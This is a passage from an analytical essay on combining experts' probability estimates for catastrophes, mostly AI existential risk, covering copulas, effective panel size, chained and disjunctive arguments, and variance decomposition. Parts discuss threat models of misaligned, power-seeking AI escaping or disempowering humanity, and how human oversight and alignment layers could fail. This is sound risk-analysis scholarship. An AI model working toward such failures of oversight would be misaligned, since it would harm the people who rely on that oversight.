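The analyst now has to decide whether the correlation contains information. Experts' answers may move together because they disagree about one underlying fact that bears on several premises. In the discussion of the essay, Bates mentioned others' suggestion that if AI turns out to be more revolutionary than expected, people will have stronger incentives to deploy it, want to give it more consequential work, and find it harder to stop. An expert who expects very powerful AI should then assign high probabilities to all three premises. Mixing those answers with a sceptic's would describe a world that neither of them expects. In that case, the analyst should keep the covariance, and the arithmetic mean for the four experts is 15.4%.

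The answers may also move together because some people are gloomy and others cheerful whatever the question, and these moods aren't evidence about safeguards or damage. Sandberg and colleagues describe something like this in the literature on alien civilisations, where the final number seems to depend heavily on the author's optimism or pessimism. If the panel's moods cancel out, the average answer to each premise is about right, and multiplying the averages gives 7.4%. If moods shift people's log-odds by equal amounts in both directions, the geometric mean of odds is the better average for each premise, and the result is 4.1%. But recombination can't remove a mood that most of the panel shares. If everyone is too gloomy, each premise's average is too high and so is the product.

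The details of Bates's survey slightly favour a common cause, because a general mood should link all the questions about equally, and the correlations mostly involved alignment. The evidence is weak, since the survey had 42 respondents and ambiguous wording. An analyst could test for a mood by asking the same experts about a few dangers that share no mechanism with the one under study, such as a dam failure. If the experts most worried about AI are also the most worried about the dam, at least part of the correlation probably comes from temperament. Asking for written reasons also helps, because an expert with a real common cause in mind can usually name it.

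### Links between the premises themselves

The premises themselves can also be correlated, even when only one person is answering. Suppose an expert sees an even chance that a hazard will be much more severe than planners expect. In the severe case, safeguards have a 60% chance of failing, and if they fail, the damage has a 50% chance of being catastrophic. In the mild case, both probabilities are 10%. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 1% = 15.5%. Multiplying the average probabilities for the two premises, 35% for safeguard failure and 30% for catastrophic damage, gives only 10.5%.

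Given that safeguards have failed, the expert's correct probability of damage is 15.5 / 35 = 44%. This is higher than 30% because a failure of the safeguards is a sign that the hazard is severe. An expert who answers 44% has already accounted for this link, so the analyst can multiply that expert's answers without correcting them.

Safeguards can depend on one another in the same way. Grossi points out that a model may include four layers of protection when there are only two, because some layers disappear if others fail. If four independent layers each fail 20% of the time, all four fail together 0.16% of the time. If they instead form two independent pairs, and the layers in each pair always fail together, all four fail 4% of the time, which is 25 times as often.

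Links between events in the world also make it risky to mix conditional answers from different people. Suppose one expert thinks safeguards often fail for trivial reasons, and puts the chance of failure at 80% and the chance of catastrophic damage after a failure at 5%. Another thinks only an extreme hazard could break the safeguards, and gives 5% for failure and 80% for damage. Both put the total risk at 4%, but pairing each failure estimate with each damage estimate produces totals as high as 64%, with a mean of 18%. Each damage estimate makes sense only for the kind of failure that the same expert had in mind.

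Something similar may have happened in the recombined estimates of alien life. In a tenth of Sandberg and colleagues' recombined draws, the number of detectable civilisations was below one ten-billionth, but the lowest of the several dozen published totals was 0.0003. This gap would arise if authors who chose a tiny value for one factor tended to choose larger values for others. In their main analysis, Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as uncorrelated in nature. They checked two possible links, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilising whole regions at once, and found only modest effects.

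### Keeping the correlation

The easiest remedy is to multiply each expert's answers together before pooling. This preserves every correlation between the answers, including those the analyst hasn't thought of, and needs no simulation. It only works if each expert has answered every question, so when someone has published an estimate of just one premise, the analyst has to leave it out or assume the missing answers.

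An analyst who wants a range as well as an estimate can resample whole experts:

1. Draw as many experts as the panel has, at random, allowing the same person to come up more than once.
2. Take all the answers of each expert drawn and multiply them.
3. Average the products.
4. Repeat many times and look at the spread of the averages.

Statisticians call this a bootstrap. With four experts, there are 256 possible draws. The average is at most 9.6% in the 32% of draws that leave out Expert 1, and at least 12.6% in the rest. The result depends so heavily on whether Expert 1 is included that an estimate of 15.4% without a range would be misleading.

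Whole-expert methods keep all of the correlation, while recombination removes it. An analyst who thinks about half of the correlation is real could keep each expert's answers together in half of the simulations and recombine the experts' answers in the other half, which gives a mean of 11.4%.

A copula allows finer control. It is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution and determines how strongly the variables move together. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, build on a theorem that the mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959. If F1 to Fn are the cumulative distributions of n uncertain quantities, meaning the probability that each falls below a given value, their joint distribution F can always be written as

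F(x1, ..., xn) = C(F1(x1), ..., Fn(xn))

where C is the copula. The analyst can therefore take the spread of answers to each premise from the panel and choose the correlation separately. With the most common version, the normal copula, a simulation works as follows:

1. Choose a correlation for each pair of premises.
2. Draw one number per premise from bell curves with those correlations.
3. Convert each number into its percentile on the bell curve.
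4. Take the answer at that percentile of the panel's answers to the premise.
5. Multiply the answers, and repeat.

If the second step produces a number at the 90th percentile for the safeguards, for example, the simulation uses the highest of the four experts' answers, 80%. With the same correlation for every pair of premises, the four-expert example gives these means:

| Correlation between premises | Mean risk |
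|---|---|
| 0 (recombination) | 7.4% |
| 0.25 | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.7% |
| 0.75 | 12.6% |
| 1 (the experts' own totals) | 15.4% |

The correlation is hard to choose. Clemen and Reilly used three methods to ask 58 business students to judge the correlations between three pairs of financial returns. The average error was about 0.25 with each method, and the students underestimated the two strongest correlations. If an analyst chooses 0.5 and may be wrong by that much, the combined estimate could be anywhere between 9.0% and 12.6%. That range is moderate compared with the effect of changing the pooling rule.

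Experts on catastrophes may do worse than the students, who had at least seen share prices move. In one of the three methods, the expert estimates the chance that, of two randomly chosen cases, the one higher on one quantity is also higher on the other. Clemen and Reilly warn that this method may be less useful for one-time events such as the extinction of a species, because the expert has to imagine a second, separate world to compare with this one.

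According to work that Clemen and Reilly cite, analysts can safely ignore correlations when the correlations are weak, when there is little uncertainty about the quantities, or when the quantities hardly affect the outcome. For example, analysts don't need a copula for a premise that every expert puts between 95% and 99%.

### How many experts a panel is worth

Correlation between experts' errors is a separate problem. People who have read the same papers and learned from the same teachers tend to be wrong in the same direction, so adding more of them does little to correct the error. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, sometimes a far smaller number.

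The formula is short when all n experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation r. If each expert's error has variance v, the variance of their average error is

v × (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

For m independent experts it would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

For 42 experts, the number who answered Bates's survey, a correlation of 0.3 gives 42 / 13.3, or about 3.2. The limit for an infinitely large panel is 1 / r, which is 3.3 here, so recruiting a thousand more people of the same kind would add almost nothing:

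| Number of experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 42 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,321 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured r for forecasts of extinction. But even a low correlation makes a large survey much less precise. At 0.3, the margin of error for 42 experts is 3.6 times as wide as it would be if their errors were independent, so a margin of 3 percentage points becomes 11. A bootstrap that resamples whole experts doesn't capture this, because it measures how much the panel's answers differ, and an error that everyone shares doesn't make them differ.

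Experts' errors may be less correlated than people fear. Cooke and Kallen tested panels that had answered questions with known answers, and could reject independence between the experts in only about half the cases, which they describe as a weaker sign of dependence than many would have expected. But they also noticed that the panels with clear dependence tended to have more test questions, so some of the other panels may have had too few questions to reveal it.

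If every pair of experts is equally correlated, shared evidence widens the margin of error and matters for extremising, but it gives no reason to change anyone's weight. The weights should change when some experts overlap more than others. If Experts 1 and 2 have worked together for years and rely on the same data, counting them as one person lowers the arithmetic mean of the totals from 15.4% to 10.5%. If Experts 3 and 4 overlap instead, counting them as one raises the mean from 15.4% to 20.2%.

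Mitchell notes that the linear and logarithmic pools don't explicitly allow for dependence between experts, and proposes a pool that uses a copula to do so. *Copula Models for Aggregating Expert Opinions* explains that this approach is attractive because the analyst can describe each expert's bias and precision separately from the dependence between experts. This kind of copula links different people's errors about one quantity, unlike the copula in the chain, which links the answers to different premises.

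Each method requires an estimate of r. The analyst can measure r on test questions from the experts' own field, or at least ask the experts which sources they relied on and give less weight to experts who name the same ones.

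## Disagreement about the structure of the model

Pooling and recombination both take the list of premises as given. Experts can also disagree about the list itself, and this structural uncertainty can change an estimate more than the choice of pooling rule does. Suppose one analyst thinks a catastrophe requires six steps in a row and gives each a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, so the risk is 0.6^6, or 4.7%. Another thinks there are three independent routes to the same catastrophe, each with a 20% chance, so the risk is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. Neither analyst used an extreme probability, but their results differ tenfold. Averaging the two results with equal weight gives about 27%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 18%, a much smaller difference than the one between the models.

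In the four-expert example, all three premises belong to a single route to catastrophe. Suppose there is a second, independent route with a 10% chance that the experts were never asked about. Including it raises the arithmetic mean from 15.4% to 23.8% and the geometric mean of odds from 2.9% to 12.6%, which reduces the ratio between the two estimates from about five to less than two.

Experts can disagree more about a model's inputs than about its structure. Beard and colleagues compared two influenza teams whose estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, even though both used the same two-factor model.

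### Long chains of necessary steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for US president. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and therefore at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

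Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of a series of stages tend to judge the later stages by what they believe today, rather than by what they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place. People also prefer moderate probabilities, so multiplying enough of them can make any outcome look unlikely.

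The first error can be large. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the first stage, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89%, and then 90% for each of the last three stages. Their product is 27%. Few people would be willing to give so many answers near 90%, and Yudkowsky thinks those who have read the most about overconfidence are especially prone to this error.

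Silver's total may still have been reasonable. A forecaster could accept 75% for the last two stages together and keep the total at 1.6% by giving each of the first four 38%. The markets' price in March is evidence against Silver's probabilities for the later stages, but not against his total.

Nate Soares makes a similar objection to Carlsmith's six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their probabilities drift towards 50% and the product drifts towards 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares worries that Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% comes mostly from the format. Carlsmith's report has both a six-premise version and a three-premise version, and each gives about 5%. This is slight evidence against Soares's worry, because a pure format effect would have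 made the three-premise estimate eight times as high, though Carlsmith may have chosen the numbers to match.

Soares's three quick estimates of 85%, 95% and 95% gave a 77% risk. Soares then correctly guessed that the six-premise version would give a lower figure, filled it in, and got 69%.

### Long lists of separate routes

Rephrasing the argument in terms of survival doesn't remove this bias. Carlsmith also wrote a version in which humanity survives if at least one of several things goes right. Assigning moderate probabilities to n such things pushes the chance of survival towards (2^n − 1) / 2^n. With six, that is 98.4%, so the risk is again 1.6%.

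Soares suggests comparing the chain of conditions for catastrophe with a chain for survival. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% risk of catastrophe. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions aren't met. If the chance of survival were 20% whenever at least one condition was missing, the total chance of survival would be 22.5% + 0.2 × 77.5% = 38%, and the risk would fall to 62%.

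Listing routes to catastrophe can also exaggerate the risk, a problem named in the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*. Adding a route can raise the total probability but not lower it. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of 9.6%. If an expert instead assigns 5% to each because 5% feels small, the total is 40%.

The total risk also depends on how the routes overlap. Three routes at 20% each give 49% if they are independent, 60% if no two can happen together, and 20% if one underlying cause triggers all three or none. Similarly, if 60% is the probability of each of the six steps taken alone, rather than given the earlier ones, the probability of all six could be anything from 0% to 60%. Two experts with such different models might therefore agree about the risk once they had worked out how the parts depend on one another.

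### The case for explicit chains

Carlsmith's main defence was that some events do require many steps. For someone to win the lottery and then die from a lightning strike during a shark attack, several unlikely things must all happen, and a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. Forecasters need skill to work out how many separate steps an argument has. If one factor, such as very fast AI progress, drives several premises, Carlsmith would make that factor its own premise. He also doubted that routes outside his premises accounted for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, adding them would at most double the estimate.

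Of his examples, Yudkowsky was most hostile to Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future technology revives people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and that nobody had suggested another route that was nearly as likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman adds that he had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand how high the estimate would have to be for him to sign up. He thinks a chain of steps makes forecasters consider each one and protects them from the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do.

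One commenter explained why forecasters may miss the links between steps even when they try to account for them. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also improve the odds of most later steps. A forecaster can't easily think through every such explanation for about 30 events. But another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used chains all the time. The evidence for either view is weak, since nobody in the exchange had compared the accuracy of forecasts made with and without chains.

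Readers of Bates's essay, which recombined survey answers to Carlsmith's premises, raised the same problem. One argued that a survey makes it worse, because some respondents will always give middling answers or fail to assume the earlier premises when judging later ones. This reader also thought that a survey built on separate routes to catastrophe would give a much higher figure and be just as misleading. Another reader disputed that the premises were necessary, arguing that people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, and that someone might deploy a misaligned system even if aligned ones were easy to build.

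Bates agreed that the essay left out most structural uncertainty, apart from a basic check with a shorter chain. He hoped to cover it in a second essay. He didn't accept that a better structure would necessarily raise the estimate, since a model in which people can more easily misuse AI might leave less risk from AI that escapes control. He also said people who think in terms of separate routes should publish their own models.

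The model assumes that people invent only one artificial general intelligence, a limitation Bates listed that could matter a great deal. If there were ten, each with an independent 1.6% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk would be 15%. The risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because whatever made the first system safe would probably help with the next. But a model of a single system can't show how much this matters.

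### Survival as layers of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four layers of protection:

- a technical plateau, where scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- a cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research that would make it so
- alignment, where AI becomes extremely powerful but its goals keep it from destroying humanity
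- oversight, where people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity

Humanity survives if at least one layer holds. With T, C, A and O for the four layers, in that order, the probability of destruction is

P(not T) × P(not C given not T) × P(not A given not T, not C) × P(not O given not T, not C, not A)

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5^4 = 6.25%. The risk rises to 66% if that chance is 90%, and falls to 0.01% if it is 10%.

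Grossi accepts the formula but thinks that 50% is too optimistic for oversight. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of the chance of successful oversight comes from such methods, the chance falls from 50% to 25% once alignment has failed. A ban on powerful AI is also a crude form of oversight, and it is no longer available once the cultural plateau has failed. If aligned AI, a ban and all other methods each contribute a third, the chance falls to 16.7%.

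Grossi also considers survival stories that aren't on the list, which lower the risk:

| Assumption | Risk |
|---|---|
| Four layers, each with a 50% chance of failing | 6.25% |
| Half of oversight depends on aligned AI | 9.4% |
| A third of oversight depends on aligned AI and a third on a ban | 10.4% |
| The original four layers plus one unlisted layer at 50% | 3.1% |
| The original four layers plus four unlisted layers at 50% each | 0.39% |

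The second row is 50% higher than the first, although Grossi describes the increase as roughly a third. The size of the increase depends on dividing oversight into equally likely kinds, and Grossi concedes that the principle behind this is controversial. An expert who properly imagined that alignment had failed would already have taken the problem into account. The adjustment therefore shows the risk of answering the fourth question carelessly, not a fault in the formula.

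The last two rows are harder to deal with because nobody knows how many survival stories are missing or how they would interact with the others. The resulting estimates differ eightfold. Grossi concludes that the model probably can't support any single figure or range for the risk, only a figure that depends on assumptions about the missing stories.

A layer that fails can also weaken another one. Grossi imagines that an accident leads to a ban and research funding disappears, but powerful AI eventually arrives anyway. By then, the methods for controlling it are out of date. An expert could allow for this by giving oversight a higher chance of failure after a failed ban. But the model would still treat every extra layer as pure protection, so a government using it wouldn't see that attempting a ban could have a downside.

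Another critic, Dung, argued in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that an incomplete list of stories may make the risk look too high. The list might omit, for example, a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which aligned systems hold back the others. Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add this as a fifth story and accepted that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and argued that such a list rarely misses the actual reason.

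The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people have a lot of experience with friends who miss parties and none with surviving extremely powerful AI. Also, 6.25% is an upper bound only if the probabilities for the listed layers are right. If Grossi is right about oversight, it could be too low even if the list is complete.

Dung also suggests combining this method with models that estimate the risk more directly and may give a lower bound. Carlsmith's chain is an example, since it covers only one kind of route to catastrophe. The true risk should lie between the two bounds if the inputs are accurate and both models describe the same event over the same period. Carlsmith considers the period up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years, so an analyst would have to ask the questions again for the same period before comparing the answers.

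### When the argument itself may be flawed

An estimate from a model is conditional on the model being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to correct for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe happens either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Writing each term as a conditional probability gives

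P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts the risk at 1 in a million, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001099

The total probability is about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the model's own figure. About 91% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so refining the model's inputs would hardly change the result.

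Correcting for the chance that a model is flawed raises very low estimates of risk and lowers very high ones, because almost any alternative estimate is less extreme. For example, a model might give a 99.99% chance of catastrophe but have a 1% chance of being flawed. If the risk is 50% when the model is flawed, the correction raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.51%. The correction makes little difference to moderate estimates unless a flaw is fairly likely.

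To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built from that theory, and the calculations. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given theory) × P(calculations correct)

Theories, models and calculations have all failed in practice. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that predated the discovery of radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple steps is a reasonable guess for calculations. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were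 scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that it contains a mistake, which is over a million times the risk it calculated.

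The collider's safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of cosmic ray collisions. But if a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this flaw in 2005, five years after the collider started running.

The corrected analysis put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate. Finding a flaw in an argument for safety therefore doesn't mean there is any danger. P(X given not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, is difficult to estimate. The best guide is probably the probability a well-informed person would have given without the argument.

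Ord and colleagues agree that the probability of catastrophe if a safety argument is flawed is very hard to estimate, so for the Large Hadron Collider they asked how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires a total risk below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume the risk was that low without a separate argument, and called for more analysis.

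Independent arguments can reduce the problem. In a 2008 safety study, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued first that any black holes from the collider would evaporate, and then that any that didn't evaporate couldn't lose their electric charge, which would make them easier for the Earth to stop. Even if both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars under cosmic rays would rule out black holes that grow quickly. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failure, all three would fail only once in a million cases. These arguments probably share some of their physics, which would make a joint failure more likely.

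### Averaging over models

The correction for a flawed argument has only two cases, sound and flawed. With several rival models, an analyst can extend it as follows:

1. List the models, and merge those that differ only in detail.
2. Ask the experts for the inputs to each model, on the assumption that it is right.
3. Calculate the risk under each model.
4. Give each model a weight equal to the probability that it is the right one, and keep some weight for the possibility that none is.
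5. Multiply each risk by its weight and add up the results.

The last step uses the arithmetic mean because the models are assumed to be mutually exclusive. Suppose the six-step model and the three-route model each get 40% of the weight, and the remaining 20% goes to "none of these", with a 10% risk. The estimate is 0.4 × 4.7% + 0.4 × 48.8% + 0.2 × 10% = 23.4%. The 10% is little more than a guess, because nobody has described the model it belongs to. Varying it from 0% to 50% moves the total from 21.4% to 31.4%. If the risks under both listed models were tiny, this guess would account for most of the estimate.

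The weights are just as hard to justify. With only the two listed models, giving the six-step model 90% of the weight gives an estimate of 9.1%, while giving it 10% gives 44.4%. Even with equal weights, the estimate depends on how the analyst counts models. Five slightly different six-step models and one three-route model, all weighted equally, give 12%, compared with 27% for one of each. The analyst should therefore divide the weight between families of models first, then between the variants within each family.

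One of Bates's critics suggested asking experts how well each model describes the risk and using their answers as weights. This is better than counting published models, because people who model the risk as a chain of events may be more likely to publish numbers. But the weights would reflect the experts' opinions of the models, and the experts may share blind spots. If the experts gave all-things-considered estimates, correcting for flawed models would count the same doubt twice.

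Averaging is wrong if one model is part of another. For example, the six steps might describe just one of the three routes. The analyst should then replace that route's 20% with the 4.7% from the six steps. With the other two routes still at 20%, the risk is 1 − 0.953 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 39%, not the 27% from averaging.

### Experts who reject the questions

Some experts will accept none of the listed models. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, another commentator on the survival stories, distinguishes risks that strike all at once from those that build up slowly, and worries about a future in which people survive with very low welfare. Cappelen and colleagues replied that their long time horizon covers slow extinction, but conceded that their definition leaves out lasting low welfare. An expert who is mainly concerned about lasting low welfare can't express that concern by changing the probability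 of any of the four layers.

When an expert refuses to give a probability, an analyst who records the refusal as 0% or 50% invents an opinion, and leaving the expert out can skew the panel. It is better to ask for the expert's overall probability of the same event and the steps or routes they would use to explain it. If they think the event itself is badly defined, their answer belongs in a separate estimate of a different event.

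In the four-expert example, suppose Expert 4 stands by the 0.05% but objects that the three premises leave out an independent route to catastrophe with a 5% chance, which raises Expert 4's total to 5.05%. If the other three had already considered that route and dismissed it, the arithmetic mean rises only from 15.4% to 16.6%, but the geometric mean of odds triples, from 2.9% to 8.7%. If they had never thought of it, the analyst should ask them about it before pooling the estimates.

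## Finding the premises on which the disagreement turns

Once the experts accept a common list of premises, an analyst can work out which of them accounts for most of the gap between their totals. In the four-expert example, Expert 1's total is about 1,000 times Expert 4's. Suppose the analyst gives every expert the panel's mean answer for the third premise, 28%, and leaves the other answers alone. The highest total falls to 20.2%, the lowest rises to 0.7%, and the ratio between them drops to about 29. The analyst can then do the same for the other two premises:

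| Premise set to the panel's mean | Highest total | Lowest total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 0.05% | 1,008 |
| Hazard arises (72.5%) | 40.6% | 0.07% | 560 |
| Safeguards fail (36.25%) | 22.8% | 0.36% | 63 |
| Damage is catastrophic (28%) | 20.2% | 0.7% | 29 |

Any other common value would give the same ratios, because it multiplies the highest and lowest totals equally.

Logarithms turn these ratios into shares of the gap. Experts 1 and 4 differ by a factor of 1.8 on the hazard, 16 on the safeguards and 35 on the damage, and the logarithms of these factors add up to the logarithm of their product, 1,008. The damage accounts for 51% of that sum, the safeguards for 40% and the hazard for 9%. Reductions in percentage points don't add up to the gap in the same way. Equalising the answers on damage alone closes the gap by 31 points, on safeguards alone by 28 and on hazard alone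 by 10, which adds up to 69 points, while the whole gap is 50.

It also matters who changes their mind. If Expert 4 adopted Expert 1's answer on the damage, Expert 4's total would rise from 0.05% to only 1.75%, because Expert 4 would still doubt the other two premises. If Expert 1 adopted Expert 4's answer, Expert 1's total would fall from 50.4% to 1.4%. Agreement on the most important premise alone could therefore bring both totals below 2% but not near 50%.

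Recombination, which mixes different experts' answers, allows another comparison. Of the 64 combinations in the example, 15 give a risk above 10% and 18 give a risk below 1%. The average answers in these two groups are as follows:

| | Risk above 10% | Risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard arises | 75% | 70% |
| Safeguards fail | 59% | 20% |
| Damage is catastrophic | 57% | 5% |

High-risk and low-risk combinations hardly differ on the hazard, but differ more than tenfold on the damage.

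The method also works for groups. In Alex Bates's survey on AI risk, multiplying the pooled answers gives 29.6% for self-described experts and 18.7% for all respondents. On the logarithmic scale, about 62% of this gap comes from one premise, that the AI's power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. The two groups' answers on the difficulty of alignment, a more commonly debated subject, differ by only about three percentage points. With 14 experts, this is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests which premise to ask about next.

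### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Experts' best guesses can be far apart while each expert is fairly sure, or close together while all of them are very unsure. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures both kinds of spread. Let Y be the quantity the experts forecast and I an expert picked at random. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y given I)] + Var(E[Y given I])

The first term is the average of the experts' own uncertainty. The second is the variance between their central estimates, which measures their disagreement.

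Suppose two experts forecast how many months a safeguard would hold. One expects 10 months and the other 14, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 4 months, which is a variance of 16. Their central estimates are each 2 months from the average, which adds a variance of 4. The total variance is 20, of which 80% comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 20% from their disagreement.

Disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty can change separately. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) applies the formula to inflation forecasts. When inflation is below the central bank's target, forecasters disagree more, but their individual uncertainty stays the same. When inflation is above the target, both rise.

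The total variance describes the spread of opinion and is a poor guide to how wrong the average forecast will be. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) showed that if each forecaster states their own variance correctly on average, the total variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement. In the example, the experts' squared errors average 16. Averaging their forecasts cancels some of the error and reduces the expected squared error to 16 − 4 = 12, but the total variance is 16 + 4 = 20.

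LEAP's roughly even split between disagreement and individual uncertainty comes from this kind of calculation. Murphy and colleagues asked each expert for a median and for 25th and 75th percentiles. They fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, mixed the distributions, and split the variance of the mixture. Across the questions in the first three waves that asked for ranges, 49% of the variance was the experts' own uncertainty and 51% was disagreement between them.

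The split varies by question. For the share of American work hours that generative AI assists, individual uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that come from AI-discovered drugs, it made up 41% for both 2027 and 2030. These questions were about AI's progress and adoption, so the 49% and 51% may not hold for catastrophes. Those percentages also depend on assumptions about the tails of each expert's distribution, because three numbers can't determine the tails.

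The formula is less useful when the outcome is yes or no. A probability p then implies a variance of p × (1 − p), whether the expert based it on years of data or a guess. For the four experts' totals, the calculation attributes 68% of the variance to the experts' own uncertainty and 32% to their disagreement. If Expert 4 had said one in a billion instead of 0.05%, these shares would hardly change. To learn how firmly the experts hold their probabilities, the analyst has to ask them for a range around each one.

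### A decomposition with scenarios

Experts may disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what it will do once it exists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) extends the variance formula to separate these two disagreements. The paper is about the American economy, but an analyst could apply the same method to estimates of catastrophe risk.

The team, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts the team contacted finished it. The team reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

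Respondents gave a probability for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator that can do most week-long freelance programming jobs. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents also forecast economic outcomes, both overall and under each scenario. For some outcomes, they gave ranges for their overall and rapid-scenario forecasts. They gave no ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the team inferred a combined distribution for those two from the other answers.

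The method splits the variance twice, first into differences within and between scenarios, and then each of these into individual uncertainty and disagreement. For the economists it gives:

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
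| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI rather than about how soon such AI will arrive. They present this as evidence against Cunningham's 2025 argument that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics".

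The evidence is stronger for the second half of that conclusion than for the first. Of the 16.1% for GDP growth, 10.5 percentage points come from the slow and moderate scenarios, in which AI is less capable, and 5.6 from the rapid one. The economists disagree more about growth under rapid progress, but they gave that scenario an average probability of only 14%, so it adds less to the total.

Another reason disagreement about scenarios makes up a small share of the variance is that the economists expect growth in 2030 to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise. If 14% of them had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain of slower progress, with the same growth forecasts, disagreement about the scenario would still have made up only about 5% of the variance. In an example the team invented to explain the method, rapid progress adds more than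 five points to growth, and disagreement about which scenario will happen contributes 11% of the variance, compared with only 3% for disagreement within scenarios.

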